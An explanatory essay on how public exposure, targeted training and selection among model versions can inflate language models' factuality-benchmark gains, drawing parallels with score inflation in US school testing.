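# Whether gains on public factuality benchmarks survive exposure of the questions

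## Factuality benchmarks and how their questions become known

A factuality benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers, which researchers use to score how often a language model states facts correctly. Language models can produce false statements, which researchers call hallucinations, as fluently as true ones. Companies often publish a new model's benchmark scores beside those of the previous model, and readers tend to take a higher score as a sign that the new model gets more facts right in general. That inference depends on the questions being representative of others that someone might have asked. It weakens once the questions are public, because developers collect much of their training text from the web, where the questions and their answers appear.

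Most of the benchmarks below are closed-book, meaning the model has to answer from what it learned in training, without a search engine or supplied documents.

### How a judge marks the answers

An item consists of a question and its reference answer. A typical item from SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in October 2024, asks "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" and has the reference answer Michio Sugeno. Models often include the name in a sentence or two, so a program that only compared strings of letters would mark many correct replies wrong. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, therefore used a second language model to grade the replies. This model receives the reply and the reference answer, and returns one of three grades.

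A reply is correct if it contains the whole reference answer and contradicts no part of it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer, even in a hedged way. A reply that neither gives the answer nor contradicts it counts as not attempted. Wei and colleagues use the example of a question asking which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply that names Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may have scored too is incorrect. A reply that only suggests looking the match up online counts as not attempted. The team read 300 graded replies by hand and disagreed with the judge on two.

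Later teams kept the grading scheme but changed the judge, so a score means little without the judge and the instructions that produced it. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found that the original judge graded long replies and nearly correct numbers inconsistently, and added acceptable ranges to the numerical reference answers. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) added a fourth grade for cases where the judge's grading is uncertain, and averages three gradings of every reply.

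Four measures come out of the grades. Write N for the number of questions, C for correct replies and I for incorrect ones.

- Accuracy is C / N, the share of all questions with a correct reply.
- Attempted accuracy is C / (C + I), the share correct among the questions that the model tried.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of those two, which simplifies to 2C / (N + C + I).
- Hallucination rate is I / (N − C): of the questions that the model did not get right, the share where it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none.

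Take two imaginary models and 100 questions. Both get 40 right, but model A guesses at nearly everything and model B often declines.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Accuracy | Attempted accuracy | F1 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 50 | 10 | 40% | 44% | 42% | 83% |
| Model B | 40 | 15 | 45 | 40% | 73% | 52% | 25% |

Guessing never lowers accuracy. The formula for F1 implies that one more attempt raises F1 whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current F1, which is about 21% for model A, and lowers F1 when the chance is smaller. So a developer can move these numbers by making a model guess more or less often, without changing what it has learned. Real models differ a good deal in how often they guess. Cheng and colleagues measured 57.0% accuracy for OpenAI's o3 and 55.7% for its later GPT-5, but GPT-5 declined 13.3% of the questions,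 compared with 1.9% for o3, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted was six points higher.

Accuracy also doesn't distinguish facts a model never learned from facts it encodes but fails to recall. Calderon and Yona (2026) argue in *Empty shelves or lost keys?* that the best models now encode nearly all the facts they were asked about and that their errors are mostly failures of recall. A score can therefore rise because recall has improved, even if the model has learned few new facts and no questions have leaked.

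### Five benchmarks

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the oldest of the five, has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. The questions target false beliefs that some people hold. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, replied that it may lead to arthritis. In the original tests, the best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. Unlike the scheme above, TruthfulQA counts any reply without a false statement as truthful, including "I don't know". A model that declined every question would therefore score 100%, so Lin and colleagues rate informativeness separately. They also made a multiple-choice version. The questions and their true and false reference answers have been on the code-hosting site GitHub since 2021.

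SimpleQA has 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. OpenAI hired people to write them from web pages, and a writer could keep a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI's own models got it wrong. A second person then answered the question without seeing the first answer, and it stayed in if the two agreed. *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), OpenAI's announcement, estimates the benchmark's error rate at about 3%, based on a third person's answers to 1,000 of the questions. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, answered 38.2% of the questions correctly. OpenAI published all the questions and answers.

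Haas and colleagues, at Google, built SimpleQA Verified from that set because they thought the original had too much repetition and too many errors. It contained, for example, 119 questions on the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They kept one question per source page, removed near-duplicates, and dropped questions whose source sites restrict the use of their pages by AI companies. After balancing the topics and checking answers against conflicting sources, they removed the easiest remaining questions, which left 1,000. These questions are also public, and they had already been exposed when the benchmark appeared because the original set had been public since October 2024.

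FACTS Parametric is one of four tests in Google's FACTS suite. "Parametric" refers to a model's parameters, the numbers that store what it learned in training. The questions reflect what users look up, and some keep the clipped form of a search query, such as "who played harmonica on the rockford files theme song" (Tommy Morgan). Cheng and colleagues required that Wikipedia support every answer, and they kept only questions that five freely downloadable models had all failed. Google published half of the 2,104 questions with their answers and withheld the other half as a private split. According to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), the data-science platform Kaggle holds the private questions and runs the tests, and the headline score averages the two halves.

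*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models and does not sell its own. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered them. One question requires the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, and a reply of 25 counts as partially correct. The model is told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which would give model A in the table −10 and model B +25.

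Jackson and colleagues published 600 of the AA-Omniscience questions and withheld the rest. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*). The current set has 3,000 questions (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). The best accuracy at launch was 39%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the best accuracy on the revised set, at 68%, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the questions changed.

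### Four routes of exposure

An item is exposed if it becomes available to a model or its developers before the test. Contamination is the narrower case in which test material, in any wording, enters the training data or reaches the model during the test. Neither term covers learning the fact itself from an ordinary source. A model that learns from Wikipedia that Tommy Morgan played that harmonica part has done what FACTS Parametric is meant to measure. The problem arises when the training text also pairs the question with its answer, because the model can then memorise the pair without improving on related facts that the benchmark doesn't test.

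Benchmark questions can most easily enter training data through verbatim copies on the web. The GitHub files with the full sets of TruthfulQA and SimpleQA are the obvious sources, but individual questions also appear elsewhere. Wei and colleagues print the Rosenblatt Award question and three others in their paper, each with its answer. Cheng and colleagues do the same with the harmonica question, and Google DeepMind's announcement repeats it without the answer. Blog posts and discussion threads also quote such examples. A developer who gathers web text in bulk will collect some of these copies unintentionally, and can remove them only by searching for them.

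Such a search works best on exact wording and can miss paraphrases. For another FACTS test, Cheng and colleagues made questions harder by rewriting them. A question about John Lennon's birthplace, for example, could become one about the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse, which has the same answer but keeps hardly any of the distinctive words. Paraphrases matter more now that developers train models partly on synthetic data, which is text written by another language model. If the model that writes practice questions was exposed to SimpleQA, it may reproduce the benchmark's questions in new words. It may also produce similar questions independently. Wikipedia is among the sources for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, so anyone who generates large numbers of practice questions from Wikipedia articles will cover some of the same facts. It is debatable whether this last case counts as contamination,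 since the developer may never have opened the benchmark.

Test questions can also influence a model without appearing in its training data, because developers train several versions of a model, or try several mixtures of training text, and keep whichever scores best. Benchmark makers plan for this. Haas and colleagues selected hard questions for SimpleQA Verified so that developers would have room to "hill-climb", meaning to improve a model step by step against the score. In its launch post, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis offers the benchmark's 600 public questions to help companies develop factual models.

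As a rough illustration, suppose that a developer has 20 versions of a model, each of which would answer 55% of questions correctly over the whole domain (the body of facts that the questions are meant to sample). On a test of 1,000 questions, luck moves each version's score by about 1.6 points either way. If the 20 scores varied independently, the highest would be almost 3 points above the true level. Versions of one model share many of their mistakes, so the real figure would be smaller for a single round of selection, but developers go through many rounds. They may also steer the training text towards the sort of trivia that the benchmark tests, which can add real knowledge, but of a narrower kind than the score suggests. Jackson and colleagues withheld nine tenths of their questions because they feared that using them in model development would push scores to the ceiling very quickly.

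The remaining route exists only when the model may use a search tool during the test, so closed-book testing closes it but not the others. A model that searches for a SimpleQA question could legitimately find the Wikipedia article behind it, or it could find a copy of the answer key. Haas and colleagues report near-perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified with tools switched on, and conclude that the benchmark is fit only for closed-book use. They do not say that any model found the key, and ordinary web pages would be enough to explain the scores. Some developers take precautions on other tests. The model card, or technical summary, in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) labels one result on Humanity's Last Exam, a public set of difficult academic questions, as "Search (blocklist) + Code", meaning that the search tool was barred from certain sites. The card does not explain why, but the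 blocklist was probably meant to keep the model from finding pages with the answers.

In December 2025 Google DeepMind reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified had risen from 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. (Haas and colleagues had earlier measured 55.3% for the older model, so repeated tests agree to within about a point.) The rise amounts to 176 more correct answers out of 1,000, far too many to be explained by luck in the choice of questions. It could reflect wider knowledge or better recall. But the questions behind the benchmark had been public, with their answers, for more than a year when Gemini 3 Pro came out, and readers cannot tell from the two percentages how much that contributed. Finding out would require testing both models on 1,000 new questions of the same kind and difficulty, which no developer or training set had ever contained, and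 seeing how much of the 17.6-point gain remained.

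## What it would mean for a gain to survive

Most readers care about the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified only as a sample, to learn how often a model is right about matters such as who won an engineering award in 2010. Daniel Koretz, an education researcher who has long studied the same problem in schools, compared a test to a political poll in an interview with Education Week (2008). A pollster questions a thousand voters to learn about millions of others, and a test maker likewise leaves out most of the subject. Koretz thought this omission was fairly harmless until people have a strong incentive to concentrate on the part tested.

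*New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, performance across the wider population of similar questions. With a random sample of n questions, the standard error of generalized accuracy (roughly, how much the score varies with which questions are drawn) is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy. For 1,000 questions and 50% accuracy, it is 1.6 percentage points. The formula assumes that the model doesn't depend on which questions were drawn, and exposure breaks that assumption. If a fifth of the questions leak regardless of the benchmark's size, a larger benchmark has a smaller standard error but the same inflation in its score.

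The domain of a factuality benchmark is best understood as all the questions that its writers could have produced from the same sources and with the same filters. The National Academies' *Incentives and Test-Based Accountability in Education* (2011) describes how officials first decide which part of a school subject to test, and test makers then narrow it further by listing the content and skills to include. Benchmark writers also narrow their subject, by requiring stable answers, favouring certain sources and removing easy questions. A gain can hold throughout the resulting domain and still not extend to, say, questions about last week's news.

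### The parts of a gain

Suppose that a model scores 50% on a benchmark and its successor scores 62%. One can write the 12 points as a sum:

observed gain = D + E + F + A + noise

- D is the domain gain, meaning the rise on unexposed items from the same domain, with the format and the willingness to answer held fixed.
- E is the additional gain on exposed items.
- F comes from practice with the task format, such as learning to reply with a full date.
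- A comes from answering more often instead of abstaining.
- Noise is luck in which items the benchmark contains and in the replies, which can vary from run to run.

In the simplest case, F, A and the noise are zero, the older model had no exposure, and one fifth of the items leaked before the newer model's training. The newer model answers 90% of the leaked items correctly and 55% of the rest, so its overall score is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 55 = 62%. The domain gain is the rise from 50% to 55%, or 5 points. The leaked items add 0.2 × (90 − 55) = 7 points of inflation. Only 5 of the 12 points of published improvement would carry over to new questions.

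This calculation assumes that the leaked items were no easier than the others. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items are more likely to appear word for word in training data, because specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and fewer copies circulate. This may be less true of SimpleQA, whose whole answer key is in one public file. Where it is true, the result changes considerably. The table below keeps the totals at 50% and 62% but makes the leaked fifth easier from the start.

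| | Older model | Newer model | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked fifth of the items | 66% | 90% | 24 points |
| Other four fifths | 46% | 55% | 9 points |
| All items | 50% | 62% | 12 points |

An evaluator who looked only at the newer model's results would see the same 35-point gap between the two groups and again infer 7 points of inflation. But 20 of those points were there before anything leaked, because the leaked items were easier. If the leaked items would otherwise have improved as much as the rest, the inflation is 0.2 × 15 = 3 points and the domain gain is 9. So an evaluator who knows which items leaked also needs the older model's results on each group.

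Abstention can matter just as much. Suppose the older model declined 20% of the questions, and the newer one guesses at all of these and gets a quarter of them right. Accuracy rises by 5 points although the newer model has learned nothing, which would account for the entire "domain gain" in the simplest case above. The 5 points would also appear on new questions, because the model would guess there too. An evaluator can find E by using new questions, but has to look at the wrong answers to find A. In this example, wrong answers increase by 15 points. Gains from format practice also survive a change of questions, and shrink only when the evaluator asks for the facts in a different form.

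The sum holds only if the two tests were otherwise the same. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) lists five things that together determine a score: the model, the software that runs the test, the effort allowed for eliciting good answers, the population from which the questions are sampled, and contamination. A new judge or a larger allowance for reasoning would add another term to the sum.

### When the leaked answer is a true fact

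If a model learns from a leaked copy of SimpleQA that Michio Sugeno received the 2010 Frank Rosenblatt Award, it has learned a true fact and will give the right answer to a user who asks about the award, so it would be odd to call that part of the score fake. By contrast, a model that memorises the answer to a leaked mathematics problem learns very little, because the problem was only there to test a method.

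A correct answer might support any of three claims. The narrowest is that the model can answer this question as worded. A broader claim is that it knows the fact in other wordings, so it can also say which award Sugeno won in 2010. The broadest is that it knows more facts of this kind, such as the winners in other years or of other awards. Readers usually take a higher benchmark score as evidence for the broadest claim, but a model can learn one award winner from a leaked item, well enough to answer in any wording, without learning any others.

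*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares models' results on original benchmark items and on paraphrases to separate memorisation from capability. The ranking of models on the paraphrases was almost identical to the usual one, with a correlation of 0.997, and only 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed contamination that clearly favoured one model over others. A good score on paraphrases is reassuring for a test of reasoning, but for a test of facts it shows only that the model knows the fact in more than one wording. The model may still have learned that fact from the leaked item. Only questions about other facts can settle whether it knows more facts beyond those in the benchmark.

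The even spread of contamination in that study matters for measuring gains. If the older and newer models benefit equally from leaked items, the benefit cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Successive models are less likely to benefit equally if the benchmark was released between them.

### Articles chosen because of the test

A harder case is when a developer finds the Wikipedia articles that a benchmark's questions came from and trains a model intensively on them, without using the questions. Lin, Berges and colleagues did this openly in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025), to find out how thoroughly a model can learn a given set of documents. They collected the articles behind the 3,449 SimpleQA questions with a Wikipedia source. They started with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, which answered 7.4% of the questions correctly before this training.

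Training on repeated copies of the articles raised the score to 15.9%, and training on machine-written questions and answers about them raised it to 47.9%. In the best single method, Active Reading, the model proposes ways to study each article, such as paraphrasing it, quizzing itself or linking it to related knowledge, and then writes study material based on them. Training on this material raised the score to 66.3%, about the same as the 65.9% the untrained model scored when it could consult the articles during the test.

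The trained model clearly answers more of the questions. It can probably also answer differently worded questions about many of the same facts, since it learned them from varied text, and it presumably learned other facts from the same articles. But those articles make up only about 0.1% of Wikipedia. If the domain consisted of one question per Wikipedia article, a 59-point gain confined to that 0.1% would raise the score on the whole domain by about 0.06 points. The questions were exposed because the researchers used them to choose the articles, though this isn't contamination, since nobody put the questions in the training data. If someone presented the gain as a gain in general knowledge, nearly all of it would be inflation.

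Lin, Berges and colleagues also trained the model on study material for all 6 million Wikipedia articles, with no extra weight on the ones behind SimpleQA. Accuracy on the full SimpleQA rose from 7.3% to 23.5%. The targeted training reached 66% on the 3,449 Wikipedia-based questions, where the broader training would have scored below 30% even if all its correct answers had been among them. The targeted run also generated several times as much text per article, so the choice of articles doesn't explain the whole difference. The rise to 23.5% is much better evidence than the targeted result that a model knows more facts of this kind, although choosing Wikipedia still favours a benchmark that draws most of its questions from there.

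### Picking the best of many versions

If the developer fixed the model before the test, the noise in the sum above averages zero. It averages more than zero when the developer tests many versions and publishes the best one, as in the earlier illustration with 20 versions. If k versions are equally good and their luck is independent, the best score will on average exceed that version's true level by the standard error multiplied by the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. That maximum is about 2.5 for 100 draws, so on 1,000 items the best of 100 versions should score about 4 points above its true level.

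| Versions tested | Expected excess, 1,000 items | Expected excess, 4,326 items (full SimpleQA) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 points | 1.2 points |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 1.9 points |
| 1,000 | 5.1 points | 2.5 points |

These figures are for 50% accuracy, and the real excess is smaller because the versions share mistakes. Each version's luck can be treated as a part common to all versions plus a part of its own. The common part raises or lowers every score together, so picking the highest score gains nothing from it. If the correlation between any two versions' luck is r, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − r).

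Image recognition gives an idea of how large r might be. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 models on the image collection ImageNet. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6, which would cut the 4 points to 2.5. Versions of a single language model may well be more alike than 66 image models from different teams.

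Selection can distort scores more when a developer uses the results of earlier versions to build each new one. For k models fixed in advance and tested on n items, Mania and colleagues give a possible error on the order of √(log k / n), but a simple strategy that combines models according to their scores can raise it to √(k/n). For 100 models and 1,000 items, those expressions come to about 7 and 32 percentage points. These are rough theoretical limits, and Mania and colleagues cite replications in image recognition that found little or no such overfitting.

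Some of the winner's lead may also be real. If the versions' true accuracies vary as much as their luck does, the best of 100 will score about 5.6 points above the average version, and half of that lead should survive on new questions. If a company chose both its old and new models from 100 versions on the same benchmark, luck raised both scores by roughly the same amount, so its effect roughly cancels in the comparison. It doesn't cancel when the older model predates the benchmark, as GPT-4o predates SimpleQA.

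Benchmark makers introduce a selection effect when they keep only questions that certain models failed, as with the five models used to filter FACTS Parametric. A newer model that would answer as many unfiltered questions correctly as one of those five, but miss different ones, will probably outscore it on this benchmark. Part of the apparent progress since those five models therefore comes from the filtering rather than from exposure or wider knowledge.

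### Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton's framework

Education researchers had to decide which score gains to believe long before language models existed. Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, proposed a way to tell meaningful gains from inflated ones. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, explains its terms. A performance element is anything that affects the score on a test or the conclusion that people draw from it. Its test weight is how strongly the score responds to performance on that element, and its inference weight is how much the element matters to the conclusion. If one treats both the score and the conclusion as weighted sums, then

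inflation = Σ (wᵢ − vᵢ) Δᵢ

where wᵢ is the test weight of element i, vᵢ its inference weight and Δᵢ the improvement on it. When both sets of weights add up to one, equal improvement on everything produces no inflation. Inflation appears when the improvement is concentrated where the test weight exceeds the inference weight.

In the original SimpleQA, for example, 119 questions (2.75% of the benchmark) are about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. Hardly anyone would give them that much weight in judging a model's factual knowledge. A developer who trained a model on a list of these dates, and raised its accuracy on the questions from 10% to 90%, would teach it only true facts and add 2.2 points to its SimpleQA score.

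Koretz calls this reallocation: teachers move effort towards material that the test emphasises and away from material that it omits. Performance on each tested element can be genuine, but it is a mistake to treat those elements as representative of the rest. Choosing Wikipedia articles for SimpleQA is an example. Coaching, by contrast, targets incidental features of the test. Koretz's example is a preparation book for a Massachusetts examination that encouraged pupils to memorise common Pythagorean triples such as 3:4:5, so that they could solve the problems without understanding the theorem. It is a mild form of coaching when a language model learns to give numbers to one decimal place because AA-Omniscience does not fully accept rounded ones. Training on leaked items comes closest to what Koretz classes as cheating, although with web text it can happen unintentionally.

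Both reallocation and coaching depend on the test being predictable. Koretz found that New York's eighth-grade mathematics tests included 12 items on one percentages standard over five years, and 11 of them took one of two forms. A fixed public benchmark is even more predictable because it reuses the same items every time. The checks that accompany a new benchmark don't address this. Wei and colleagues estimated SimpleQA's error rate and tested its judge before any developer had a reason to optimise for the benchmark. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, endorse the argument that evidence of validity gathered when little depends on a test is inadequate once people use the test to hold schools accountable.

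The obvious remedy is an audit test, a second test of the same domain that nobody has prepared for. Researchers have used such tests to check gains in schools. Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers’ Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, raise a serious objection to the method. Two tests usually support somewhat different conclusions, so even a meaningful gain on one will carry over only partly to the other. They conclude that simply comparing the two is useful only when the disparity is very large. Koretz gives an example from the 1970s, when little depended on the scores. Iowa pupils' results fell almost twice as fast on one standard test as the same year groups' results did on another test a grade later.

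The training on all of Wikipedia shows the same thing for language models. It raised accuracy by 16 points on SimpleQA, but by only 2 on Natural Questions, which has a more natural spread of facts, and by 4 on TriviaQA, which comes from trivia websites. An auditor who expected equal gains would have attributed most of the SimpleQA improvement to inflation, although the researchers had given SimpleQA's articles no special weight. More likely, the other gains were smaller because those benchmarks cover better-known facts, many of which the model had already learned.

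Koretz and Hamilton suggest finding out which aspects of performance improved and comparing those with the conclusions people draw from the score. *Using IRT DIF Methods to Evaluate the Validity of Score Gains* (Koretz and McCaffrey, 2005) explored a statistical version of this, based on methods for detecting items that are unusually easy or hard for one group compared with another of the same overall ability. Applied over time, such methods can identify items that became easier than general improvement would explain. They work less well if preparation has made all the items easier together, because then no item stands out.

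The objection has less force when the audit test uses new questions from the same writers, sources and filters. A real domain gain should then carry over almost in full, apart from noise and accidental differences in difficulty. Noise still limits what an auditor can detect. Suppose two models take a public set and a new set, each with 1,000 items, and agree on most items. The difference between the measured gains then has a standard error of about 2 points. The 7 points of inflation in the simplest example would stand out, but the 3 points in the version with easier leaked items could easily be luck.

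## What human testing found when questions became known

American schools have the longest record of how scores change as a test becomes familiar. Since the late 1980s, researchers have compared gains on tests that teachers prepared pupils for with results on tests that teachers did not prepare them for. Organisations that license and certify professionals have studied what happens when candidates see particular questions in advance.

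### Every state above average

In the 1980s John Jacob Cannell, a physician in West Virginia, noticed that pupils in his state kept scoring above the national average, although the state did poorly on other measures. He surveyed the other states and reported in 1987 that all of them scored above the national average on their elementary school tests. As Phelps (2010) recounts in *The Source of Lake Wobegon [updated]*, people called this the Lake Wobegon effect, after a radio show's fictional town where all the children are above average.

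The result is possible because the "national average" came from a sample of pupils the test's publisher had tested years earlier. Later pupils could all beat that sample if schools had improved, or if teachers had got to know the test. Teachers could easily do so, because a school district could buy the test off the shelf, let them read the questions beforehand, use the same form (one version of a test) every year, and mark the answers itself. Cannell mainly suspected cheating and lax security, but he also listed outdated averages and the exclusion of weak pupils.

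His survey can't show what share of the gains was real, because he had no audit test. Other researchers then compared state results with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that Ho and Polikoff describe as low-stakes but not no-stakes. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) reports that these researchers concluded the gains of the late 1980s were partly spurious. Koretz, Linn and colleagues then tested pupils themselves.

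### A district that went back to its old test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues studied a large, poor urban district that they agreed not to name. The district gave its third-graders one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986 and another from 1987. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The figures below are mathematics scores for the median school, in grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 means the seventh month of third grade and was the national median for pupils tested in spring.

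| | 1986 | 1987 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old test | 4.25 (in use) | not given | 3.83 (researchers' test) |
| New test | not given | 3.7 | 4.3 |

On the old test, the pupils of 1990 were about four months behind those of 1986, although scores on the new test alone suggest that the district fell back when the test changed and recovered within three years. The publisher of the old test had also set a higher national average since 1986, and against that average the 1990 result drops to 3.7.

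The share of the gain that carried over can't be calculated exactly, because nobody gave the old test in 1987. But pupils scored 3.7 in 1987 on a test new to their teachers, and 3.7 in 1990 on a test their teachers no longer used, and the national averages for the two tests were of similar age. On this rough comparison, none of the six-month gain carried over.

Five of the 36 schools had much larger gaps, scoring at least a year lower on the old test than on the new one, and the worst was more than three years lower. Changes in the pupil population don't explain the overall decline, since the average share of minority pupils hardly changed. In reading, by contrast, the median school dropped eight months when the test changed and had recovered only one of them by 1990. There was therefore little gain to inflate, and the median school did about equally well on both tests that year.

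The researchers also wrote their own test, which covered the same content as the district's new test but included open-ended questions and multiple-choice questions with more than one right answer. They gave it in two other districts as well so they could adjust for the harder formats. After that adjustment, 707 pupils who had ranked at the 61st national percentile in mathematics on the district's test ranked at the 46th on the researchers' test. In reading, 620 pupils fell from the 42nd percentile to the 35th.

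In a smaller comparison, between 133 and 136 pupils per subject took a parallel form of the new test, with different questions but the same content and difficulty, a few weeks after the district's own testing. Surprisingly, their results were within two percentile points of their first scores in every subject, and in mathematics they were at the 78th percentile both times. If the pupils had simply memorised answers, they should have done worse on the parallel form. Practice from the earlier sitting might have offset a small drop, but it could hardly have offset one of 15 points.

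So the teachers had probably prepared pupils for the test's usual topics and formats, not for its exact questions. An auditor who used only the parallel form would have found no inflation in mathematics. The same could happen with a factuality benchmark. New questions from the same writers and sources would expose memorised answers, but they wouldn't reveal that a developer had concentrated on the topics those writers prefer.

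### State tests against an outside test

Kentucky introduced a state test, KIRIS, in 1992 and rewarded or penalised schools according to their results. In 1998 Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron compared the gains on KIRIS with Kentucky's results on NAEP. The table gives these figures in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. It also includes an earlier comparison in Kentucky and one in New York, both cited in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016).

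| | Gain on state test | Gain on NAEP | Share on NAEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, grade 4 reading | about 0.75 | none | 0% |
| Kentucky, grade 4 mathematics | 0.61 | 0.17 | 28% |
| Kentucky, grade 8 mathematics | 0.52 | 0.13 | 25% |
| New York, grade 8 mathematics | nearly seven times the NAEP gain | | about 15% |

In Texas, Stephen Klein and three colleagues at the research organisation RAND made a similar comparison in 2000. Gains on the state test were several times those on NAEP. The state test also showed the gap between white pupils and pupils of colour closing quickly, while on NAEP it widened slightly. Some of the progress was real, because Texas improved faster than the country as a whole in fourth-grade mathematics on NAEP. Koretz, Jennings and colleagues put the gains in several such studies, including those of Kentucky and Texas, at two to six times the NAEP gains, so between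 a sixth and a half of the improvement appeared on NAEP.

The economist Brian Jacob studied Chicago, which from 1996 made some pupils repeat a year if they scored too low on a commercial test. Scores on that test rose sharply relative to the city's earlier trend and to other large Midwestern cities. Younger pupils showed no such improvement on a state test that had few consequences. Jacob looked at individual questions and attributed the gains to greater effort and to skills specific to the test.

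These shares probably underestimate what pupils had learned, because NAEP covers somewhat different material from any state test and pupils may not try as hard on a test that doesn't count. But neither reason easily explains why a gain of three quarters of a standard deviation would vanish.

Koretz and Barron also compared results within the Kentucky test, which repeated some questions from year to year. In mathematics, schools with large overall gains tended to have a bigger gap between their results on repeated and new questions. This comparison doesn't depend on NAEP, and it suggests that familiarity with particular questions contributed to the gains in Kentucky, though apparently not in the 1991 district.

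Studies of private coaching for the SAT, a college admission test, have found much smaller effects. Koretz, Jennings and colleagues consider these studies weaker because the studies compare students who chose coaching with students who didn't, then try to adjust for the differences. SAT coaching also differs from a school reorganising its lessons around a test for years.

### Audit items inside the test

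Outside tests aren't available for every subject and year, and they never match the state test exactly. Koretz and Anton Béguin therefore proposed the self-monitoring assessment, in which test makers put audit items into the ordinary test. An audit item covers material that pupils should know but avoids the patterns that teachers have learned to expect. For example, test makers might detect pupils who have only memorised Pythagorean triples by setting a problem whose answer isn't a whole number and allowing calculators.

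Koretz, Jennings and colleagues ran three pilot studies using audit items to detect score inflation in New York's mathematics tests for grades 4, 7 and 8. They chose New York because its officials had already admitted that scores were inflated, so a working method should detect inflation there. Some audit items varied the familiar wording or presentation of questions. Others covered parts of the state's curriculum that the test had always left out, or topics that the curriculum omitted. The first study put six audit items into trial versions of the test, which were given to small samples of pupils. Another put up to four into each version of the live test. The remaining study used questions on previously untested parts of the curriculum, which the state had added when it lengthened its tests.

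For each pupil, the team subtracted the share of audit items answered correctly from the share of ordinary items answered correctly. The audit items may have been harder, so this difference alone doesn't measure inflation. Results from the first year of the testing programme, before teachers knew what to expect, would have shown whether the audit items were harder, but those items didn't exist then. The team instead checked whether the difference was larger among pupils whose teachers had the most reason to prepare them. Schools gained most by moving pupils over the "proficient" mark, so the team looked at pupils who had fallen up to three points short of it the year before.

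In grade 4, these pupils had a larger difference than others on all seven usable versions of the test, and each result was statistically significant. Both usable versions in grade 7 showed the same pattern, but in grade 8 only one of four showed it clearly. Poverty also predicted a larger difference in several of the trials, though less strongly.

The team had to discard nearly half the versions because a handful of audit items measured each pupil too unreliably. Some audit items were probably also too similar to the ordinary ones to detect score inflation. In one grade 8 trial, the state seems to have made the whole test less predictable, and the audit items then no longer stood out. The pilots therefore support the idea of audit items, but they don't measure how much New York's scores were inflated. They also suggest that an auditor needs far more than four to six items per test-taker,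 which is difficult with children but easy with language models.

### Security or stakes

Richard Phelps rejects the usual explanation for these results, which blames high stakes. He argues that Cannell had found cheating and lax security, and that other researchers turned those findings into evidence against high-stakes testing. By a strict definition, a test has high stakes only if law or regulations attach serious consequences to the score, such as denying a pupil a diploma. All but one of the tests in Cannell's reports were low-stakes in that sense. Phelps also reanalysed Cannell's data and found more inflation in states with traditionally weak results, whether or not they ran a high-stakes programme. He concludes that lax security causes inflation regardless of the stakes. He also objects that the 1991 study did not name the district or the tests it relied on.

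Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a high stake. Cannell and the researchers whom Phelps criticises included public embarrassment. One of those researchers found that by 1990 the media ranked schools or districts by test results in 40 of the 50 states. Phelps agrees that administrators wanted to advertise rising scores, but he doesn't call that a stake. His analysis therefore shows that scores can inflate without formal penalties, but not that they inflate when nobody cares about them.

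The parallel-form results in the 1991 study are harder to reconcile with his account. If teachers had leaked the questions or changed pupils' answers, scores should have fallen when the researchers gave the same pupils different questions. They barely changed, but they fell a long way on a test with different formats. Better security would also have done little about predictable topics. Neal (2013) argues in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives* that the features that make a test reliable also make coaching worthwhile. A test maker who wants to compare this year's scores with last year's has to keep the tests similar, and teachers can exploit the similarity.

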